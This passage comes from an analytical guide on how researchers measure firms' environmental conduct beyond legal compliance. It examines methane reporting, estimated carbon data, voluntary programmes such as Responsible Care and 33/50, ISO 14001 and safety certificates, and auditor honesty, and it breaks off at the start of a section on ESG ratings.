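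Sherwin and colleagues (2024) compiled nearly a million aircraft measurements of oil and gas sites in six American regions. On average, about 3 percent of the gas produced escaped, roughly three times what the government's national inventory implied. The rate ranged from under 1 percent in one region to more than 9 percent in another. The inventory draws on companies' reports but isn't identical to them, so the factor of three doesn't apply to any particular company. The variation is a more serious problem for ranking firms, because two companies with similar equipment can report similar emissions and leak very different amounts.

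In 2024 EPA revised the methane rules to close some of these gaps, with most changes applying to emissions from 2025 onwards. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that one industry consultant expected the new method to multiply some companies' reported methane by four to ten, while another expected an increase of roughly 16 percent. Both forecasts could be right if a few companies account for most of the change, and the new method would then also change how companies rank. EQT, a large gas producer, has already cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. Researchers who compare 2024 with 2025 could easily mistake the change in method for worse conduct unless they recalculate both years using the same method.

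### Carbon figures that nobody reported

Studies of investors usually require emissions data for whole companies. Many companies publish none, so commercial data vendors fill the gaps with estimates. One simple method is to multiply a company's sales by the average emissions per dollar of sales in its industry.

Suppose that average is 200 tonnes per million dollars. Two companies with sales of $500 million each get an estimate of 100,000 tonnes. One has installed efficient furnaces and actually emits 60,000 tonnes, while the other emits 140,000. The estimate doesn't reflect the first company's furnaces, and if the company raises its prices and its sales grow by 10 percent, its estimated emissions also rise by 10 percent. Within an industry, the estimate is sales multiplied by a constant, so it contains no information about beyond-compliance conduct.

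A prominent paper, *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021), found that American companies with higher total emissions earned higher stock returns, and interpreted this as compensation that investors demand for carbon risk. *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) separated companies' disclosed emissions from a vendor's estimates and found the link only in the estimates. The link also disappeared when emissions were divided by sales. Companies whose sales grow quickly tend to have rising share prices, so an emissions variable based largely on sales can correlate with returns even if investors ignore carbon.

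Bolton and Kacperczyk disputed this in a published reply, defending total emissions as the right measure of a company's exposure to carbon risk. They have a point about exposure, since a carbon tax would fall on total tonnes, but that doesn't make the estimated figures a valid measure of effort. Vendors generally mark which numbers they have estimated, so any study of conduct should at least report its results without the estimates.

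### American reporting rules in 2026

The greenhouse gas programme may not last. About 8,200 large emitters report to it (E&E News, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 source categories (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). EPA (2025) also proposed to end reporting for natural gas distribution and to suspend it for the rest of the oil and gas industry until the 2034 reporting year. The proposal does not affect the TRI.

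In February 2026 EPA moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later. According to *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a review by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the programme was still legally in force in July and EPA appeared to be planning another postponement. Many companies want to keep the programme, partly because it helps them show foreign governments and customers that their products have a low carbon intensity. Santarsiero found that oil and gas companies had publicly urged EPA to preserve the programme while the industry pressed to weaken the methane rules.

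State programmes could fill part of the gap, but their figures won't always be comparable. California is preparing to require companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to disclose company-wide emissions, and in June it postponed the first deadline from August to November 2026. New York will collect reports from individual sources, starting in 2027. It converts other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents using their warming effect over 20 years, whereas California and the federal programme use 100 years. A tonne of methane counts as about 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 28 over 100. A site that emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 500 tonnes of methane would report 24,000 tonnes under the federal method and 52,000 under New York's.

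## Using membership of voluntary programmes

Many firms publish no emissions data, but most organisers of voluntary programmes list their members, so researchers can usually find out whether a firm has joined one. Some researchers use membership as a proxy, assuming that members do more than the law requires. Others study whether a programme changes what its members do.

### One set of figures, three answers

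Suppose the average member of a programme released 100 units of pollution before the programme began and 80 a few years later. Over the same period, the average non-member's releases fell from 50 to 35.

| | Members | Non-members | Which group looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level afterwards | 80 | 35 | Non-members |
| Fall in units | 20 | 15 | Members |
| Fall in percent | 20 | 30 | Non-members |

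The programme's organisers would probably publicise the 20 percent fall in members' pollution. That figure alone doesn't show whether the programme reduced pollution, because non-members' pollution fell too. Comparing the two groups' pollution levels doesn't show it either, because members polluted more to begin with.

Both comparisons of changes are forms of difference-in-differences, a method that uses the change among non-members to estimate how members would have changed without the programme. If members would have cut as many units as non-members did, they would have ended at 85, so the programme saved 5 units per member. If they would have cut by the same percentage, they would have ended at 70, so the programme added 10 units per member.

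Data from before the programme can help a researcher choose how to compare members with non-members. Suppose that in an earlier period of the same length, members' pollution fell from 125 to 100 and non-members' from 62.5 to 50. Both fell by 20 percent, which favours the comparison in percent. On that measure, non-members cut pollution faster once the programme began, while members kept cutting it at the same rate. Something close to this happened in the American chemical industry.

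### Responsible Care

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the American public thought badly of chemical companies in general. The programme's six codes contain more than 100 management practices but do not require any particular level of performance. The pollution code, for instance, calls for ongoing reductions in waste but does not specify an amount, and King and Lenox note that a firm could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

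Firms assessed their own progress. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a hired consultant knew how far each firm had got. At the time of her review, the association said it had never expelled a member, although some firms had reportedly resigned under pressure to do more.

King and Lenox tested the programme with the relative emissions scores described earlier. The 3,606 plants in their sample belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but these were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

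Firms that polluted more than others of their size and industry were more likely to be members. So were larger firms, firms in more polluting industries and firms with well-known names. King and Lenox identified the well-known names by asking business students which companies they recognised. A researcher who took membership in 1990 as a sign of low emissions would therefore have got the relationship backwards.

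Dirty firms might still have joined in order to improve, so King and Lenox also estimated

yearly improvement = a + b × membership + c × current relative emissions + other characteristics

where improvement means a fall in a firm's relative emissions score. They found that b was −0.045 for firms and −0.021 for plants, both statistically significant. Members improved more slowly than non-members with similar starting points.

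That result depends on the adjustment for starting points. The simple correlation between membership and improvement was −0.004, practically zero. Members look slow only because dirtier firms generally improved faster and members, though they were dirtier, did not. But some of that faster improvement is luck. A firm that has a spill one year will usually do better the next, as King and Lenox point out, while a firm with old equipment stays dirty until it replaces the equipment. If members were dirty mostly for lasting reasons, the regression predicts too much improvement for them and so exaggerates how slow they were.

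A fixed-effects regression deals with this by giving every firm its own intercept, which removes lasting differences between firms. The effect of membership was then no longer statistically significant. It shrank to −0.009 at the plant level but grew in size to −0.070 at the firm level, where its standard error nearly tripled because the regression can estimate the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are cautious about asserting that the programme slowed members down, and more confident that it did not speed them up.

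In their data, the two groups diverged after 1990. Non-members' total emissions began to fall about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' fell less than 2 points a year faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by drawing the attention of activists and customers to firms outside it. If so, non-members are a poor guide to what members would have done without the programme, and comparing the two groups understates its benefits. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so the programme may have had little to do with the change.

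The programme may have benefited its members even if their emissions did not change. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the association formed its new institution. A firm might therefore pay its dues for that protection alone.

### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to address selection bias. An instrument must affect whether a firm joins without otherwise affecting pollution at the plant being studied. A firm joins with all its plants at once, so they used the characteristics of its other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining costs Dow less, and its plant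 in Louisiana becomes a member too, even though that plant faced no pressure.

This works only if Dow doesn't apply in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. That is a strong assumption about large companies, particularly in a programme meant to spread good practice.

Single-plant firms have no other plants to use as an instrument, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger added three more instruments: the share of plants in the same industry that belonged to the programme, whether the firm belonged the year before, and whether it was in the trade association before the programme existed. For an otherwise average plant, membership the year before raised the predicted chance of current membership from 1.7 percent to 91 percent. But a firm may have joined years ago because it polluted heavily, and then its past membership carries the same selection bias as its current membership. Gamper-Rabindran and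 Finger reduced this risk by controlling for each plant's pollution in the previous year. Their instruments also passed the standard statistical tests, though an invalid instrument can pass them too.

In an ordinary regression, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was more than 20 percent higher than that of comparable non-members. With instrumental variables, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give a 95 percent range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of firm that joined. Harrison expected selection to make programmes that offer only recognition look better than they were, but here it made the programme look worse.

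The same working paper is also the source of the claim that members raised their pollution intensity by 7 to 9 percent. Those figures appear only when the paper splits the years into shorter periods, and they are significant only at the 10 percent level. With four three-year periods, the estimates are 9, 5, 2 and 9 percent.

The version published in 2013 gives a still larger increase of 15.9 percent. That figure is for total pollution, while the working paper's figures are for pollution per employee, but the published increase per employee is almost the same, at 15.1 percent. The sample had grown to 3,278 plants, and the previous year's membership was no longer used as an instrument for the full sample. Either change could have affected the estimate. The 15.9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the comparable figure in the working paper is 3 to 5 percent, so the gap between drafts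 is wider than it first seems. It would be unwise to rely on the size of an estimate that changes this much, though neither version found that members cut their pollution.

### Members' safety record

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

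In the raw figures, members had more accidents than non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same work, gives 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. The researchers estimated a large benefit by using the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consists of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument for membership. Firms with a high share had to cut those pollutants anyway, so joining cost them less, and the rules on emissions had little to do with explosions or falls.

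Their model implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-members. That is possible if the most dangerous plants joined, but it is a lot to infer from one instrument and 304 accidents, and the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Matching members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics lowered the estimated benefit to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Since members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, this implies a reduction of about 29 percent, from 2.25. That is more plausible, although matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

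The programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that closer attention from senior managers can prevent accidents fairly cheaply and save the firm money on liability and insurance, whereas cutting emissions often takes new equipment. Membership of a single programme could then be a reasonable proxy for one kind of conduct and a bad one for another.

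The American Chemistry Council, the trade association, makes bolder claims. It reported a third consecutive year of record employee safety in *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record Employee Safety Performance* (2026). It also describes its members as "5x safer" than manufacturing as a whole and "3x safer" than the chemical business overall. *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) gave the figure for manufacturing as "4x".

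These claims can be true even though members have more accidents per plant, because the association compares injury rates among workers and members' plants are bigger. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution data, which cover the same years as the accident study, the average member plant had 264 employees and the average non-member plant had 102. Dividing the accident rates by those numbers gives roughly 0.6 serious accidents a year per 10,000 workers at members' plants and 1.1 at non-members' plants, so members had about 45 percent fewer accidents per worker despite having about 40 percent more per plant.

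Neither rate measures the programme's effect. Large firms may have safer jobs, newer equipment or more safety staff whether or not they join a programme. The association also reports that its members' employee injury rate has fallen 26 percent since 2017. Like the members' 20 percent in the worked example, this is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group.

Changes in who reports can distort such totals too. In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024*, members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2 percent since 2017, but the number of facilities reporting them had grown 14 percent, so emissions per reporting facility fell by about 10 percent. If the new facilities were small, though, the older ones might not have improved.

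### Adding outside verification

From 2005, the association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. If the programme had been weak because nobody checked on members, they should then have started to improve faster than non-members.

An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) shows the problem from the worked example in real data. In a simple comparison before and after 2005, the gap between members' and non-members' average emissions shrank by about 58,000 pounds per plant, a statistically significant change. In proportional terms, however, members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. Reporting only the result in pounds would have suggested that certification worked.

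*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions across several models. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study is more likely to have had too little data to detect a real benefit.

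### 33/50 and the choice of method

EPA launched 33/50, its first voluntary programme, in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, hence the name. EPA considered the programme a great success and reported that companies had met the goals a year early.

However, it measured the reductions from 1988, three years before the programme began. If releases had fallen by 10 percent every year from 1988, they would have been down 34 percent by 1992 and 52 percent by 1995, meeting both targets without any programme.

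Khanna and Damon (1999) compared participants with non-participants and found that the programme had led to significant reductions. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that this effect vanishes once the analysis includes time effects. Time effects are separate intercepts for each year, which absorb whatever changed for all firms in that year. Without them, the programme's estimated effect can include a decline that occurred across all firms. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) studied the chemical and metal industries and also found no reduction. In some cases, participants' pollution rose relative to non-participants'.

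Other researchers disagree. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, list several studies that found reductions, including one that found them at plant level but not at firm level. Careful studies can disagree partly because joining seems to have changed how regulators treated both participants and non-participants. Participants could expect fewer inspections, and inspectors could spend the time they saved on non-participants. If non-participants then cut their pollution, the programme would look ineffective because it had affected the comparison group. Technology that spreads from participants to other firms has the same effect, and a study that allowed for such spillovers found a larger benefit than earlier studies had.

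Zhang and Khanna propose that the conflicting averages combine two kinds of participant. In their theory, joining lowers the pressure on a firm at first, because it looks green. But the public watches participants more closely, and the risk that critics will accuse a firm of greenwashing (claiming credit for environmental effort it hasn't made) rises steeply with its emissions. Heavy polluters that join therefore clean up, while lighter polluters can make less effort.

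To test this, they estimated from the data the emissions threshold at which the effect changes. Among plants that joined in the first year, those above the threshold emitted 55 percent less than they would have outside the programme, and those below it emitted 113 percent more. The average effect, a 25 percent reduction, does not describe either group.

This could explain much of the disagreement, but it needs to be confirmed with other data. When Zhang and Khanna included plants that joined in later years, the increase among lighter polluters disappeared and both groups showed reductions. They suggest that the threshold may vary by year of joining, so pooling the years obscures it. The increase could equally have been peculiar to the smaller sample. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a similar pattern in Responsible Care, where the estimated effect on pollution intensity was worse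 at cleaner plants than at dirtier ones.

### Climate programmes and bank pledges

Climate Wise was an EPA programme of the 1990s that encouraged manufacturers to cut greenhouse gases. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census records to match participants with similar non-participants and compare the two groups' energy spending. They found virtually no effect on fuel costs. Electricity costs rose by 3 to 5 percent at first, but the increase vanished after two years. Energy spending is an imperfect stand-in for emissions because it also moves with prices, but both groups record it for their own accounts, so the study did not rely on what participants chose to report about themselves.

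In a meta-analysis of studies of several voluntary programmes, Darnall and Sides (2008) found that participants overall did not improve more than non-participants. Such an average can hide large differences between members, as in the 33/50 programme.

Banks' net-zero pledges pose the same problem, but the link between promise and result is less direct because most of the emissions come from the companies that banks lend to. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez used European lending records to compare banks that had made climate commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks did not withdraw from high-emission sectors any more than the others, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

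The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the largest group of banks with net-zero pledges, lost the big American banks around the beginning of 2025 and stopped operating that October. Anyone who measures commitment by membership would record a collapse in 2025. But if membership had little effect on lending, leaving may have had little effect too.

### When membership carries information

Membership of a programme is more informative when firms choose it separately from membership of their trade association. A chemical company that wanted its association's lobbying also had to accept Responsible Care. By contrast, Nash describes an environmental programme for American textile makers that members of their association could choose whether to join. About a third joined, and they tended to supply clothing companies with codes of conduct, such as Levi's and The Gap. Joining that programme was at least a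 decision about the environment, or about customers who cared about it.

It also matters whether anyone can see and punish a member that does nothing. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to police their own safety. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

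Yet a list of the institute's members would be almost useless for ranking nuclear companies. Programmes in concentrated industries often sign up nearly every firm at about the same time, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note. Membership can then hardly distinguish between firms, so some of the programmes most likely to change conduct may have the least informative membership lists. Voluntary commitments signed by most of the leading AI developers have the same problem. In such cases researchers have to compare what members do after joining, or compare the whole industry with a similar one that has no programme.

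The meaning of membership can also change while the members stay the same. According to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite, in 1988 laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the activities that Responsible Care originally required, and by 2002 they covered 75 percent. A firm that joined at the start and did exactly what the codes asked would have been well beyond compliance in 1988, but by 2002 the law would have required most of the same practices.

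## Using certificates and audits

A firm can join many programmes just by signing up, but it has to satisfy an auditor to get a certificate. Certificates therefore look like better evidence of beyond-compliance conduct than membership, although outside auditing had no visible effect on emissions when Responsible Care introduced it. The strength of the evidence depends on what the auditor checked and who paid for the audit.

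The best-known environmental certificate is for ISO 14001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. More than 670,000 organisations hold one, according to CSQA's *The new ISO 14001:2026 has been published*. ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to AI.

### What the auditor checks

ISO 14001 requires a plant to manage its effects on the environment in a repeating cycle. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries* (Blackman 2011) breaks the cycle into five steps. The plant adopts an environmental policy, makes a plan with targets that it sets itself, carries out the plan and documents the results, periodically audits its own performance, and corrects whatever went wrong. The plant hires an outside auditor to verify that it has done all this, and the certificate lasts three years.

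Under ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), a firm may claim to conform only if it meets every requirement, but none of the requirements specifies an amount of pollution.

Suppose Plant E releases 500 tonnes of a pollutant a year and sets a target of 490. It gets down to only 495, records the reasons and revises its plan. Plant F makes the same amount of the same product and releases 50 tonnes, but has no formal management system. Only E can get a management-system certificate. A standard that requires a certain level of results would rank F above E. The EU Ecolabel for paper, for instance, limits how much a mill may pollute for each tonne it makes.

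A certificate doesn't even establish that a plant obeys the law. ISO 14001 supposedly requires compliance with local environmental rules, but Blackman notes that auditors apply this requirement more strictly in some places than in others. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) says that a plant has to commit to better compliance but doesn't have to show any improvement to keep its certificate.

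Potoski and Prakash estimate that a firm initially spends between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant to set up an environmental management system and have it audited. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a firm has put some effort into managing its environmental affairs.

A new edition of ISO 14001 came out in April 2026. ISO promises "a more direct link between actions and measurable outcomes", but also says that the standard's purpose has not changed. *ISO 14001 revision*, published by DNV, which sells certification, says the revision aims to clarify existing requirements and add few new ones. Researchers can probably treat the two editions as the same measure.

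### Reading the certificate itself

Certificates are short. The Bureau de normalisation du Québec's (2024) certificate for a pulp mill in Saint-Félicien lists the standard, the address, the dates and one activity, the manufacture of chemical pulp. It contains no discharge figures. The Bureau de normalisation du Québec's (2023) certificate for a mill in Dolbeau-Mistassini also lists the effluent treatment plant and the landfill site. The shorter description doesn't prove that the Saint-Félicien audit excluded effluent, but a researcher studying water pollution would need to check whether it did.

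The issue date on a certificate can also mislead. Saint-Félicien's certificate is dated June 2024, but the mill was first certified in May 2000, and a different certification company handled the earlier cycles. A researcher who took the issue date as the date of adoption would be off by 24 years, and any "before" and "after" comparison would cover two periods in which the mill was certified.

### Do certified plants obey the law more often?

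Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants with large air emissions, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent out of compliance with air pollution rules. To deal with selection bias, they modelled which plants would seek certification and used that model to adjust the comparison.

Certification reduced the time out of compliance by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or 28 days a year, though the paper rounds this down to about 25. The standard error is large, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 52 days.

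Most of this effect comes from the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash report that certified plants were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified plants 12.5 percent, a difference of only 4 days a year. For certification to have saved 28 days, the certified plants would have had to spend about 19 percent of their time out of compliance without it, far more than the uncertified plants did. That is possible if troubled plants sought certificates. (The printed averages are also hard to reconcile with each other. Elsewhere the article gives 11.4 percent as the average for all plants, which can't be right if 96 percent of them averaged 12.5.)

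The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions in 1995–1996 affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. This is doubtful, because more can go wrong at a plant with more pollution to control. Potoski and Prakash say that their result doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the model relies on unobserved influences following a normal distribution, which nobody can check. Certification was also linked to better compliance in several simpler models, which supports their result.

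Blackman found no such benefit in Mexico. His data cover 80,611 plants and other businesses, 298 of which obtained certificates between 1999 and 2009. A fine from the environmental regulator roughly doubled a plant's chance of seeking certification over the next three years, so some certificates went to plants that were not already clean. He matched each certified plant with uncertified plants of similar size, sector, trade links and history of fines.

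Certified plants received an average of 0.023 fines a year after certification, or about one fine per plant every 43 years. The matched plants received almost the same number. With fines this rare, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Blackman calculates that he can rule out only reductions of more than 42 percent of the certified plants' own rate of fines. That is about 30 percent of the rate they would have had without certificates, which is the usual base for expressing a reduction.

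Fines also depend on how often inspectors visit. If the Mexican regulator inspected certified plants less often, the plants could have received fewer fines without behaving any better. If it inspected them more often, the additional fines could have hidden a real improvement. Blackman had no inspection data to check for either.

Both studies also measure only conduct that the law requires, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that certificates are a valid measure of what firms do beyond the law.

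### Do they pollute less?

Studies of emissions come closer to measuring beyond-compliance conduct, but their results also conflict. Potoski and Prakash's other 2005 paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, covers more than 3,000 American plants and finds that certified plants reduced emissions more than uncertified ones. Blackman also cites a Japanese study in which certified factories cut waste and natural resource use.

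The results for pulp mills are less encouraging. *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry* (Barla, 2005) used monthly data from 37 plants between 1997 and 2003. Certification did not reduce suspended solids or the volume of wastewater. Oxygen demand was lower in the first year after certification, but the improvement didn't last. Over the whole period, emissions fell significantly only at the mills that never adopted the standard.

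A researcher with data for only the first year would have reported a success on oxygen demand. Mills may try hardest around the time of their first audit, which could explain this result. The flat trend at certified mills is harder to interpret, because mills that had already made large cuts would have had less left to do. Comparing the two groups' discharges at the start would help show whether the certified mills made little effort or had little room to improve.

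PR Newswire's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026) makes a much larger claim, based on preliminary research on 83 countries in which 1 percent more certificates went with 0.14 percent lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This is a correlation between national figures. The number of certificates has grown almost twentyfold since 2001, so if the relationship were causal and held throughout that period, certificates alone would have cut emissions per unit of GDP by about a third. An effect that large is hard to believe because the standard sets no emission limits.

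### Certificates without systems, and systems without certificates

Some plants have an ISO 14001 certificate but don't really use the environmental management system it covers. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate greening through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified Canadian organisations and found that adoption tended to be ceremonial, with organisations going through the motions to look as if they conformed. Nine cases can't show how common this is, and Boiral wrote in a 2015 project description for Université Laval that most empirical studies had found the standard beneficial.

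According to *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements*, the vast majority of plants that adopt an environmental management system, or parts of one, never have it certified. Studies that compare certified and uncertified plants put these plants in the uncertified group, even though they may manage their pollution in much the same way as certified plants.

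Both problems shrink the measured effect. If certified and uncertified plants are otherwise alike,

measured effect = true effect × (share of certified plants using a system − share of uncertified plants using one)

Suppose using a management system cuts a plant's emissions by 10 tonnes. If 70 percent of certified plants and 40 percent of uncertified plants use one, a comparison of the two groups will show an average difference of only 3 tonnes per plant. A study may therefore find that certification has little effect even when the management system is useful.

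King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), as summarised by Blackman, found that American plants that adopted a management system reduced their toxic emissions, and that certifying the system brought no further reduction. Researchers who want to know whether a plant manages its pollution seriously would do better to ask about its practices, for example whether it did its internal audits and fixed the problems they found. The answers would still be self-reported, so they would need checking against documents.

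### Safety certificates and injuries

The evidence is more favourable for workplace safety certificates. The main standard was OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO 14001, it covered only procedures, but *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that certified American workplaces were safer on average.

The study's data are unusually good. The 2021 version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, combines records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury figures for individual workplaces, so the companies that sold the certificates had no control over the measure of safety.

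A certificate is informative to a buyer choosing a supplier whether certification made the workplace safer or safe workplaces sought certification. But someone deciding whether to make other workplaces get certified needs to know which of these happened.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, conclude that certification does cause improvement. They studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets and found gains in safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. Such broad gains call for some caution. A safety system could plausibly raise productivity, but firms may also be more likely to seek certificates when business is going well or when new managers are improving everything at once.

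### What happens when the plant pays the auditor

All of these certificates depend on auditors, whom the firms normally choose and pay. The best evidence on how this affects the auditors' reports comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator.

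Under the rules, an auditor could lose its licence for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a different system, with four changes:

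- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks.

Toward the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants audited under the old system and found that the audits were badly inaccurate. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but 59 percent of the re-checks exceeded it.

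| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have reported numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The re-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, perhaps because inventing a number that just passes is cheaper than documenting an excellent one. The false reports would therefore have hidden some unusually clean plants as well as dirty ones.

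Researchers can look for this kind of bunching in any set of audit results that has a pass mark. Bunching can also occur without fraud, because plants may aim just below a limit, or a regulator may set the limit where plants can just meet it. Duflo and colleagues could dismiss both explanations because the re-checks showed no similar cluster.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the difference was due to the incentives and not to more honest auditors signing up.

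Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduced the effect to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

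The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Re-checks would be easy to add to most certification schemes, and even if they didn't improve auditors' behaviour, they would show researchers how wrong the audits are.

The 29 percent figure doesn't carry over to ISO 14001, because the Gujarat auditors measured pollution against legal limits, whereas an ISO 14001 auditor mostly examines a management system. But ISO 14001 auditors have the same conflict of interest, and false statements about procedures may be harder to catch than false pollution readings because there is no measurement to repeat. Certification companies also limit their liability, as SGS (2024) notes on the certificate it issued to a Canadian pulp mill. Even so, the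 managers and regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed repeatedly described outside audits as a safeguard against deliberate shirking. Audits may well prevent complete neglect without being reliable enough to rank one plant above another.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many could not escape because exits were locked and windows had bars. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Unlike ISO 14001, SA8000 sets some requirements for the conditions themselves, including health and safety.

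A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson. No certificate can rule out arson, but a safety audit should establish whether people can get out of the building. A factory can unlock its doors for an auditor's visit and lock them again afterwards, so one visit is weak evidence about the exits on other days. Barred windows are much harder to hide, which suggests that the audit was poor and not just badly timed. A study using certificates as a proxy for safety would have counted the factory as safe on the day of the fire.

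### Questions to ask about a certificate

| Question | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the standard set a level of results? | If not, collect data on emissions or injuries as well. |
| Did the site meet its legal limits in the same year? | Look up its permit and violations separately. |
| Which activities and addresses does the certificate name? | Use outcomes from those activities only. |
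| When did the site first get a certificate, and has it ever lapsed? | Count from the first date, and keep sites that later dropped out. |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and did the site know the date of the visit? | Give more weight to assigned auditors and surprise visits. |
| Has anyone repeated the auditor's checks? | Use the differences to estimate the error. |
| How often does this auditor refuse a certificate? | If it almost never does, treat the certificate as proof of payment. |
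| How many similar sites have one? | If nearly all do, find another way to tell them apart. |

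## Using ESG and KLD ratings

ESG rating agencies work mostly from documents, so they can cover far more firms than auditors, who visit the sites they certify. The data company LSEG scores more than 16,000 firms, according to ESG Today's *LSEG Launches New Sustainability Ratings and Analytics Solutions Suite*. Researchers like ratings because they provide a ready-made score for almost every large company.

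### From documents to a score

According to the trade publication Trellis, a rating agency decides which issues matter in an industry, gathers information about each company, and weights that information to produce a score.

Agencies get their information in quite different ways. Delmas, Etzion and Nairn-Birch (2013), in *Triangulating Environmental Performance*, compared three of them:

- KLD, short for Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini, relied on media reports and other public information.
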